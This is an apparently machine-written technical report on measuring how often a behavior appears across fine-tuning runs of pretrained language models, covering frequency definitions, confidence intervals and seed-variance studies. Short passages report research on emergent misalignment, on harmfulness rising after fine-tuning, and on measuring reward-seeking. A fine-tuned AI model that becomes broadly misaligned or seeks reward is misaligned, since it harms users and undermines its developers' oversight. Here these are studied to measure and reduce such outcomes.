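# Estimating how frequent a behavior is under fine-tuning of a pretrained model

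## What it means for a behavior to be frequent under fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network on a small, chosen set of examples, after a long first stage of training on general data. The examples rarely determine how the network will act on inputs unlike them. If a developer repeats the same fine-tuning many times, the resulting networks can behave alike on the examples but differently on other inputs, and some behaviors will come up more often than others. Estimating the frequency of a behavior under fine-tuning means quantifying how often it comes up, preferably before doing the training. Researchers have several methods for this, and they do not all measure the same thing.

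A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting its weights until it predicts ordinary text well, which generally takes large amounts of computing power and data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is the pretrained model, or base model, with weights θ0. Fine-tuning starts from θ0 and adjusts the weights again on narrower data. At each step, an algorithm called an optimizer takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss (a score of how badly the model fits the examples), and moves the weights a short way in that direction. The learning rate controls the size of each move.

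Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Many developers instead train an adapter, a small addition to weights that stay frozen. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known kind, low-rank adaptation, which adds a matrix product BA to a frozen weight matrix W0. If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two was enough even where the full rank was 12,288. A starts with random Gaussian numbers and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

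The seed is the number from which a computer generates a run's random choices. In a LoRA run, these are mainly the order of the batches and the starting value of A. A has no effect while B is zero, but its starting value can matter later in training. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) argues that A works more like a random low-rank perturbation than a store of learned knowledge. If A hardly changes during training, the adapter can respond only to the r input directions set by the seed.

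*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many predictors that do equally well on new data like the training data. The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which can have many solutions. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give a clear example in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer"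 and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The training data did not determine whether a model would learn to use grammar or merely check that the same words appear.

When several solutions fit the fine-tuning data, the starting weights and the training procedure determine which one the model learns. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses the usual term, inductive biases, for whatever leads a learner to favor some solutions over others, and adds that pretraining can give a network an entirely different set of them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured the effect in a synthetic setting. They pretrained a small six-layer model 278 times on statements about the geometry of cities, changing only the initial weights and the data order, and then fine-tuned each copy on a new task that never mixed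 two groups of cities. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on questions that did mix the groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The median model scored 0.89 on questions of the kind it had trained on. When they fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with fourteen seeds each, the seed mattered much less than the choice of pretrained model, except for models near the borderline between generalizing and failing. The synthetic setting may exaggerate the effect, but the result is reason enough to define any frequency relative to particular starting weights θ0.

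### Behaviors, and the map from weights to functions

A network with weights θ computes a function f_θ. The parameter-function map takes θ to f_θ. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines this map formally. The map is many-to-one. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. EleutherAI, a research group, stresses in a blog post that the map is also independent of any task, because it doesn't involve training labels.

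*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that randomly drawn weights give simple functions much more often than complicated ones. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) calls the chance of getting a function f this way its a-priori probability, P(f). Both papers concern networks before any training. For fine-tuning, the question is what share of the weights around θ0 gives each function.

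A language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could test, so nobody can observe the whole function it computes. In this report, a behavior is therefore a yes-or-no property b of the function that depends only on its outputs on a stated set of inputs E, with b(f) = 1 if the function f has the property and 0 if not. Similarly, Mingard and colleagues counted two image or text classifiers as the same function if they gave the same labels on a fixed test set, which let them estimate probabilities by sampling. A behavior such as "answers in the language of the question on all 200 of these prompts" groups functions more coarsely than this, and many different functions share it.

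Most properties of interest come in degrees, so the definition needs a threshold. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of a Llama model with about a billion weights on the same data, changing only the seed, and their harmfulness scores on a benchmark of unsafe requests ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. If "harmful" means a score of at least 0.7, all five copies are harmful, but with a threshold of 0.8 the result depends on the seed, and with 0.9 none of them is harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment after fine-tuning also depends on the choice of judge and cutoff. Even a precisely defined behavior doesn't determine which goal a network pursues, since networks with different goals may give the same outputs on all of E.

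### Three frequencies

The most direct quantity is the **run frequency**. Let T(θ0, D, s) be the weights that a training recipe T reaches from θ0 on data D with seed s. Then

$$F_{\text{run}}(b) = P_s\big[\,b(f_{T(\theta_0, D, s)}) = 1\,\big].$$

Only the seed is random. The pretrained weights, the data and the rest of the training recipe stay fixed, including the optimizer, the learning rate, the number of steps and the adapter rank. One estimates the behavior's frequency by fine-tuning with many seeds and counting the runs that show the behavior. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks per experiment, which was feasible because the networks were small. They also trained from scratch, so every initial weight was random, whereas all fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained weights θ0. For large models, the compute required is the obstacle, and *Planted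 in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds, notes that comparisons across seeds are rare for this reason.

The **weight-space frequency** requires no training at all. One draws a random change Δ to the pretrained weights from a chosen distribution μ and tests the altered network:

$$F_{\text{weight}}(b) = P_{\Delta \sim \mu}\big[\,b(f_{\theta_0 + \Delta}) = 1\,\big].$$

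Now Δ is random, while θ0 and μ stay fixed. The solution density in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) is a frequency of this type. *Neural Thickets* adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.005 to every weight, and the behavior it counts is scoring at least m higher on the task than the unaltered model. One can also draw random adapters, but LoRA's usual initialization sets B to zero, which makes every draw identical to the base model. The experimenter therefore has to choose a distribution for B.

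The **base-model frequency** leaves the weights alone and samples text. For a prompt x,

$$F_{\text{base}}(b) = P_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,y \text{ shows } b\,\big].$$

For base-model frequency, only the choice of tokens is random; the weights, prompts and sampling settings stay fixed. The property belongs to a single output y rather than to a network. A base-model frequency of 5% means that one network shows the behavior in one output in twenty, whereas a weight-space frequency of 5% means that one network in twenty has the behavior, perhaps on every prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) gives one reason to care about base-model samples anyway. It shows that a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes drift from the base model, amounts to a Bayesian update with the base model as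 the prior.

### Before and after the data

Any of these numbers can answer a question about networks in general or about networks that fit the fine-tuning data, and confusing the two is easy. The prior frequency of b is its share among all the draws, before the data have ruled anything out. The conditional frequency is its share among the draws that fit, where "fit" means something definite such as a loss below a set limit. For a behavior A, Bayes' rule in its odds form connects them:

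$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{fit})}{P(\text{not } A \mid \text{fit})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(\text{fit} \mid A)}{P(\text{fit} \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second compares how readily networks with and without the behavior fit the data.

The second factor can differ from 1 even when the data are ambiguous, meaning that solutions with and without the behavior both fit. It is 1 when comparing two complete functions that both fit, because Mingard and colleagues give a function likelihood 1 if it matches every training label and 0 otherwise, so the two functions keep their prior odds. But a behavior includes many functions, most of which may not fit the data, and the share that fits can be much larger among functions with the behavior than among those without it, or the reverse.

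Run frequency is already conditional on fitting the training data if every run ends with a good fit. Mingard and colleagues ensured this by stopping each run at the first pass with no training errors and discarding the runs that never got there. Run frequency has no obvious prior counterpart, because the data influence each step of training.

In a hypothetical example, an experimenter draws 1,000 random adapters for a pretrained model and checks whether each one fits the fine-tuning data and whether it shows behavior A on other inputs.

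| | Shows A | Does not show A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the data | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Does not fit | 170 | 790 | 960 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The prior frequency of A is 200 in 1,000, or 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Of the adapters with A, 15% fit, compared with 1.25% of those without it, a ratio of 12. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 12 × 1/4, or 3 to 1, so the conditional frequency is 75%. Counting directly gives the same result, since 30 of the 40 adapters that fit have A.

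The experimenter then fine-tunes the model 100 times with different seeds. All the runs fit the data, and 55 show A. Finally, she samples answers from the base model, and 5% show A.

These results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The 75% estimates how often A appears in adapters that are drawn at random and kept because they fit. The 55% estimates how often A appears after a training run. The samples are small, with standard errors of about 7 and 5 percentage points, but the 20-point gap is probably not due to chance. The optimizer moves from θ0 in small steps and may reach a solution without A first, even though adapters with A are more numerous overall. Or random adapters may barely pass the threshold for fitting while trained ones pass it easily, in which case the two percentages condition on different events. Under the volume hypothesis, training finds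 each kind of solution roughly in proportion to the volume of weights that implement it, so we would expect the two percentages to be closer. The 5% measures the model's behavior before fine-tuning. It would matter to someone deciding whether to release the base model as it is, but using it to predict the other two percentages requires further assumptions about how training uses what the base model already does.

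### Why a pretrained model has no prior of its own

A pretrained model's prior over behaviors is undefined until someone specifies a procedure for sampling weights. For a network trained from scratch, a natural candidate is the distribution that supplies its initial weights, which Scherlis and Belrose (2025) use as one of their measures in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Fine-tuning starts from a single point, so the experimenter has to choose a distribution around it, and a behavior's frequency depends on that choice. Suppose the distribution is random noise of scale σ added to the weights. When σ is close to zero, every altered network acts like the base model, so the frequency is either 0 or 1, except in borderline cases. When σ is very large, the frequency is measured over networks that the noise has broken. Adapter rank is another such choice,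 because rank-1 and rank-64 adapters spread their changes over the weights differently.

Run frequencies likewise depend on the recipe. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimizer changes which solution training reaches, as well as how fast. In one of their small experiments, training from identical weights with two different optimizers produced measurably different internal representations. They think the choice of optimizer matters more for large pretrained models, whose architecture can no longer be changed. Initialization also matters. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives some initialization regimes in which the fine-tuned result depends heavily on pretraining and others in which the dependence is weak.

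The evidence on learning rates is more mixed, and comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model misbehave broadly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the intended task. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Both findings can hold if the learning rate mainly affects how far training goes, and has much less effect on which of several equally good solutions it reaches. In that case, a report of a run frequency should state the final loss as well as the recipe.

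## Counting behaviors across many fine-tuning runs

To estimate a run frequency by counting, an experimenter first defines the behavior, including the test inputs and any threshold. She then fine-tunes the same pretrained model with n different seeds. If k of the resulting networks show the behavior, the estimate is k/n. The procedure is the same when someone has deliberately built a training set that two rules fit equally well.

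Some runs may never learn the task, so a report needs to give the behavior's frequency both among all runs and among successful runs. Choosing the threshold before seeing the scores also matters, because an experimenter who has seen them can often find a threshold that makes the behavior look common or rare.

### How many runs it takes

With independent seeds, k has a binomial distribution whose unknown probability p is the run frequency. The Wilson interval is a standard 95% confidence interval for p. With p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

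$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 55 runs out of 100, the interval goes from 45% to 64%. For 11 out of 20, it goes from 34% to 74%.

A behavior can have a nonzero frequency even if it never appears in the runs sampled. If its true frequency is p, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If the behavior appears in none of 100 runs, the bound is 2.95%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no cases.

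Comparisons cost more. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a change to the data raises a behavior's frequency from p₁ to p₂. She wants 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size) at a 5% significance level (a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference). Each arm of the comparison then needs about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

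runs. Telling 1% from 2% takes 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs per arm and 4,600 in all. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 per arm. Counting runs is therefore practical mainly for common behaviors. Rare outputs of a single network are a cheaper target, since sampling text costs far less than training.

Testing many checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from one run is not a substitute for doing many runs. Each checkpoint develops out of the one before and they all share a seed, so a run that develops a behavior will probably show it at most of its later checkpoints. If every pair of c checkpoints has correlation ρ, together they carry about as much information about the frequency as c / (1 + (c − 1)ρ) separate runs. Yang and Park give some idea of how large ρ can be, although their checkpoints come from pretraining. They fine-tuned 266 of their small pretrained models from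 an earlier pretraining checkpoint as well as from the last one, and the two scores correlated at 0.84. At that correlation, 20 checkpoints carry about as much information as 1.2 runs.

Similarly, adding test questions makes the score for one network more precise but gives no information about the next seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a LoRA fine-tune with only the seed changed and scored each run on a fixed benchmark, with no randomness in the answers. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually quote as the error bar.

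### What the BERT experiments found

McCoy and colleagues designed their 100 BERT runs to show which shortcuts a model learns. Their out-of-distribution test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which simple heuristics give the wrong answer. One of these heuristics is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. HANS has thirty kinds of example, and the seed mattered for only some of them. Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects averaged 19% with a standard deviation of 17 points across runs, so it depended heavily on the seed. No run scored above 4% on passives, where the correct answer is, for example, that "the senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "the senators helped the managers". If the behavior is getting at least half the passives right, it occurred in 0 of 100 runs, and the rule of three puts its frequency below 3% for this BERT, this data and this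 recipe.

On average, pairs of the 100 models agreed on 93.1% of the ordinary test examples. McCoy and colleagues think the loss surface probably has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, which would make the choice among them essentially arbitrary. They did not examine the loss surface, so this is a conjecture.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, 2,100 times across four classification tasks to find out which random choice matters. On three of the tasks they combined each of 25 initializations of the output layer with each of 25 data orders, and on the fourth they used 15 of each. The output layer holds only 0.0006% of the weights, but its starting values mattered about as much as the data order. On RTE, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had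 a standard deviation of 6.9 points over all runs, 6.6 with the initialization fixed, and 6.7 with the data order fixed. Squaring these figures suggests that either choice by itself accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. The rest comes from the particular combination or from other noise, which can't be separated with only one run per combination.

Dodge and colleagues also argue that some seeds are better than others, since the best and worst seeds differed significantly on every task. But they picked the best and worst after seeing the results, which weakens this evidence. With 25 equally good seeds and 25 runs each, chance alone would typically put the top and bottom averages about 2.8 standard errors apart, which gives p ≈ 0.005 in an ordinary test. Five of their eight p-values are about that size or larger. The other three are much smaller, so some seed effects are probably real.

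Some of the runs on the three smaller tasks diverged and did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. On two of these tasks, the scores formed two peaks. When this happens, few runs may score near the average, so counting the runs in each peak is more informative.

### How much of the spread is real

Part of the difference in accuracy between runs comes from which examples are in the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest length, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan also split the test set in half. The top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage on the first half was luck with those particular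 images.

Jordan also derived a way to estimate how much the networks differ in underlying quality. Let err_i be 1 if a run gets test example i wrong and 0 if not, and let err_S be the run's error rate over all m test examples. Then

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{m}{m-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right),$$

where each variance is over repeated runs. The sum is the variance that the test score would have if every example were an independent coin flip with its own bias. Whatever variance remains reflects networks that are better or worse on new examples too. For the fully trained classifiers, this gave a standard deviation of 0.033 points, about a twentieth of the original variance.

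This is reassuring for ordinary training with ordinary tests, but Jordan found two exceptions: unstable fine-tuning and test sets unlike the training data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points on new examples. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the seed variation that Dodge and colleagues saw in the same model probably mostly reflected real differences between the fine-tuned models. For 1,000 classifiers trained on photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Jordan does not know why variance appears with such a shift, but the result fits the BERT results on HANS. It means that a behavior defined on unfamiliar inputs can vary between runs even when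 ordinary test scores are stable.

When a behavior is defined by a threshold, whether a borderline network counts as having it can depend on which prompts were sampled. Suppose a network gives the answer of interest on 80% of all prompts. Its score on 200 random prompts has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so with a threshold of 80% it will pass on about half of such prompt sets. Testing each network again on a fresh set of prompts shows how many borderline results depend on the prompts chosen.

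### Repeated runs of larger models

Studies of larger models mostly use only one or a few seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tuned 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, because more seeds would have needed substantially more computing time. Its stated uncertainty therefore includes variation from the evaluation data but omits much of the variation between runs.

A few seeds can be enough when an effect is large and consistent. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, harmfulness varied between five seeds, but every fine-tuning setup tested raised it well above the base model's level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned a model five times on synthetic documents and checked how often it then preferred one style of Python code over another. The paper concludes that a single run gives a reasonable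 estimate in this kind of setting. But each run used a different random selection of documents from the same pool, so the experiment measured how much the result depends on the choice of documents. The paper notes that the experiment doesn't bound the variation across optimizer seeds, models or settings.

Small samples are least adequate when the results have two peaks. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image models to judge whether two shapes are the same and then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of objects. With one pretrained model and training set, most of the five seeds gave nearly 100% accuracy, but one was much worse. The Wilson interval for one run in five goes from 4% to 62%, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but gives very little information about how often. The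 main results give the median of the five runs, which hides the failure. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) found a similar split when training small models to imitate larger ones, using three to six seeds per condition. In one condition, a single seed collapsed to a score of 0.9%. The paper claims to establish that such collapses happen and explicitly leaves their rate open.

Runs with similar scores can also behave differently. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two runs disagreed on about 5% of the answers on average. On a smaller task about causes and effects, they disagreed on 32%. A count based on overall accuracy would miss a behavior that affects only which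 questions a network gets wrong.

### When the pretraining varies too

In each of these experiments, every fine-tuning run started from the same pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues guessed that their models would have varied even more if they had also redone BERT's pretraining. Yang and Park's 278 pretraining runs provide the most detailed evidence on this question.

The model is trained on statements about cities in a synthetic world, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appears only as a numbered label. The statements don't include coordinates, so the model has to infer a map from the relations. The new fine-tuning task asks for the angle between two line segments, each joining two cities, and an answer within 10 degrees counts as correct. In the training questions, all four cities are in the Americas or all four are elsewhere. The test questions mix cities from both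 groups, which is easier if the model has placed all the cities on one map.

Yang and Park count a model as generalizing if its accuracy on mixed questions rises above 0.205 at some point during fine-tuning. They chose this cutoff because models trained on no data relating the two groups reached at most 0.20. Of the 278 models, 62 (22%) passed, with a Wilson interval from 18% to 28%. Only 15 models reached 0.30.

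Pretraining loss did not predict which models were good. The 10% of models with the lowest loss included two of those 15, about as many as a random 10% would. Yang and Park also fine-tuned checkpoints with nearly identical loss, and the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

The seven pretrained models that they fine-tuned with fourteen seeds each had these scores on mixed questions.

| Pretrained model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
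|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Good | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Borderline | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Borderline | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Borderline | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Poor | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Poor | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

The pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variance in these 98 runs. That figure is probably inflated, since Yang and Park deliberately picked models ranging from good to poor. When they chose 43 pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds, the share was 74%.

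An experimenter who had only the very good model would count 14 generalizing runs out of 14, while one who had only one of the poor models would count 0 out of 14. Each count is accurate for its own checkpoint, but neither is close to 22%, the frequency for the pretraining recipe as a whole. Fine-tuning one checkpoint repeatedly is enough for a developer who wants to know what fine-tuning will do to that particular base model, but a claim that pretraining on a certain kind of data tends to produce a certain behavior requires several pretraining runs.

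Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone explains the difference between good and poor models. Using ten pretraining seeds, Yang and Park pretrained a new model for every combination of one seed's initialization with another's data order. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initialization did with other data orders, or its data order with other initializations.

### Copying what a good model has learned

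Yang and Park attribute the difference to the models' internal representations, the activation patterns that stand for each city. When they fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. With coordinates shuffled between cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the gain came from the correct geometry.

They then tried to copy a good model's representation into two poor models. They continued pretraining each poor model on ordinary text, with an added penalty for the squared distance between its fifth-layer activations and the good model's, and kept the penalty during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.08 to 0.27 in the other. For comparison, they trained the same two models to match the good model's output probabilities on the pretraining text. The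 KL divergence between their outputs and the good model's fell from 0.060 to 0.026 nats in one and from 0.095 to 0.021 in the other, but accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.07 in both. Making the output-matching penalty five times heavier raised accuracy only to about 0.11. Two base models can therefore produce similar text and still have very different run frequencies after the same fine-tuning.

The copied representation did not last without the penalty, though. When Yang and Park removed the penalty before fine-tuning, one model reached 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. The successful version changed the fine-tuning recipe as well as the starting weights. So the experiment is strong evidence that representations matter, but it does not show that installing a good one in a checkpoint is enough to change the result of ordinary fine-tuning.

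They repeated part of the work on Pythia, a family of language models whose smaller sizes each have ten public pretraining seeds. They fine-tuned models of 160 million and 410 million weights on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked which country a person lives in, using people whose home city was stated but whose country was not. Accuracy across the ten seeds ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller size and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger. Copying a strong seed's representation into the weakest 160-million model raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 for a control that kept the model close to its own original representation. At 410 million weights, copying at the deep layers beat this control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying at shallower layers added little. Matching outputs again gave about the same accuracy as plain fine-tuning.

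The Pythia experiments are stronger evidence for the distillation result than for the lottery. Yang and Park compared the ten pretrained models using a single fine-tuning seed, so the ranges mix differences between the models with variation from fine-tuning. The ranking also depended on the fine-tuning recipe. The 410-million-parameter model that did best when a penalty kept its representation stable scored only 0.30 under plain fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range.

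Yang and Park say they don't know whether the effect persists in large models. Their main experiments used a six-layer network and one geometric task, which is much easier for a model that has a single coherent map. Large models train on far more varied data, which might make their representations more alike from seed to seed. Yang and Park also found no property of a pretrained model that reliably predicts its result. Their best predictor was how well a linear formula could compute the answer from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The top tenth of models by this measure included 7 of the 15 good ones.

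### Separating the checkpoint from the recipe

A two-level design measures both kinds of variation. The experimenter pretrains J models with different seeds and fine-tunes each one K times. Let p_j be the run frequency for pretrained model j. The frequency for the pretraining recipe is the average of p_j over all possible pretraining seeds, and the share of all JK runs that show the behavior estimates it with variance

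$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_j)}{J} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\,p_j(1-p_j)\,]}{JK}.$$

More fine-tuning seeds shrink only the second term. As an illustration, suppose the recipe frequency is 22% and the pretraining seed accounts for 74% of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome. (Yang and Park's 74% is for accuracy scores, so the figure for a yes-or-no behavior could differ.)

| Pretrained models | Fine-tuning runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
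|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 36 points |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 12 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 11 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7 points |

An experimenter who fine-tunes a single pretrained model 40 times cannot detect the problem, because the 40 runs may agree perfectly. If she instead fine-tunes several pretrained models once each, she gets the best estimate for the recipe but cannot separate the two sources of variation.

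Treating runs that share a pretrained model as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. In one of Yang and Park's experiments, the model saw data relating the two groups of cities only after pretraining. None of the 25 runs generalized to mixed questions, and the paper gives a 95% upper bound of 11% on the rate of generalization. But the 25 runs came from five pretrained models with five fine-tuning seeds each. If the pretrained model fully determines the outcome, there are only five independent observations, and the bound is 45%.

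The best split of a budget depends on relative costs. If pretraining one model costs R times as much as one fine-tuning run, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

$$K \approx \sqrt{R \times \frac{\mathrm{E}[\,p_j(1-p_j)\,]}{\mathrm{Var}(p_j)}}.$$

Yang and Park's pretraining took about 20 times as many steps as their fine-tuning, so with the 74% figure the best K is about 3. If pretraining took 10,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning, the best K would be about 60. The formula still assumes that the experimenter can pretrain several times, which is the main obstacle for large models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated pretraining of a three-billion-weight model for only one of its data mixtures, using three seeds. Even so, its experiments at that size took about 1.07 trillion tokens.

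Pretraining seeds also matter in models somewhat larger than the Pythia models that Yang and Park used. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) pretrained models of 1.3 billion weights with eight seeds and found that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order stayed the same and only the initial weights changed. The models were tested before any fine-tuning, so these results don't show how much a fine-tuned behavior would vary. Measuring that takes the least compute with models that someone else has already pretrained repeatedly. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new Pythia training runs, which together with the originals give ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. A two-level study at those sizes needs no new pretraining.

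## Testing random changes to the pretrained weights

Estimating a behavior's frequency by counting fine-tuning runs requires a full run for each observation. Estimating its frequency in weight space takes far less compute, because the experimenter only has to run each randomly altered model on the test inputs. The draws are independent, so she can run them in parallel and compute confidence intervals the same way as for fine-tuning runs. She can also regenerate each altered model from its seed, so she doesn't need to store the models.

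For a task score s, Gan and Isola define the solution density as

$$\delta(m) = P_{\epsilon \sim N(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\,s(\theta_0 + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta_0) + m\,\big].$$

The solution density δ(m) is the chance that random noise of scale σ raises the score by at least m. Because it measures improvement over the unaltered model θ0, it is zero for every positive m if θ0 already scores 100%, even if nearly all of the altered models are excellent. To estimate how common a behavior is, rather than how common an improvement is, one replaces the inequality with a yes-or-no test of the behavior.

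### Noise scale and noise rank

The result depends on σ. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) studied how noise changed which next token OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, ranked highest. They tried to reproduce these changes with a linear approximation, which assumes that each weight keeps affecting the output at the rate it has at θ0. The approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes at σ = 0.001, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. It therefore predicts most of the changes caused by small noise, but not most of those caused by larger noise. Gan and Isola measured solution density at σ = 0.005 but selected useful models at 0.001 to 0.003, so a density measured at the first setting may not hold at the second.

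The rank of the noise also affects which kinds of changes are tested. Suppose the experimenter draws random adapters BA of rank r, with independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation σ_B in B and σ_A in A. Each entry of BA then has variance rσ_A²σ_B², so setting σ_Aσ_B = σ/√r makes the average squared change per weight the same as for full-weight noise of standard deviation σ. Even then, full-weight noise moves the layer's output in unrelated directions for unrelated inputs, while a rank-1 adapter moves it along the same line, given by B, for every input, because A times the input is a single number. Random adapters of low rank thus mostly test changes that shift the output in similar ways for many inputs. The published searches for useful models add noise to the weights directly, and it is not yet known how often random adapters would succeed at the same tasks.

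### Density and scale

Gan and Isola tested random changes to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Solution density rose with every increase in model size, for several values of m. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the share of altered models that at least matched the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Gan and Isola suggest this may partly explain why reinforcement learning with random rewards sometimes helps, since a change in an arbitrary direction has a good chance of improving the model. The models were instruction-tuned, so θ0 here already includes some training after pretraining.

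Part of the rise may come from larger models' tolerance to noise. Gan and Isola used the same σ at every size, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that larger models withstand more noise. If σ = 0.005 damages a model with half a billion weights, few of its altered copies can improve, even if smaller changes would help. When Gan and Isola used smaller noise, selected the best copies of this model and let them vote, its GSM8K score rose from 39.9% to 54.1%. Voting accounts for some of that gain, but useful changes do seem to exist close to θ0. Measuring each model's density at several noise scales would help show how much of the rise comes from noise tolerance.

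They also asked whether the same altered models do well at everything. They scored 500 altered copies of each model on seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and ranked the copies on each task. From the correlations C_jk between the rankings for tasks j and k, with M tasks in all, they computed what they call spectral discordance:

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j \ne k} C_{jk}.$$

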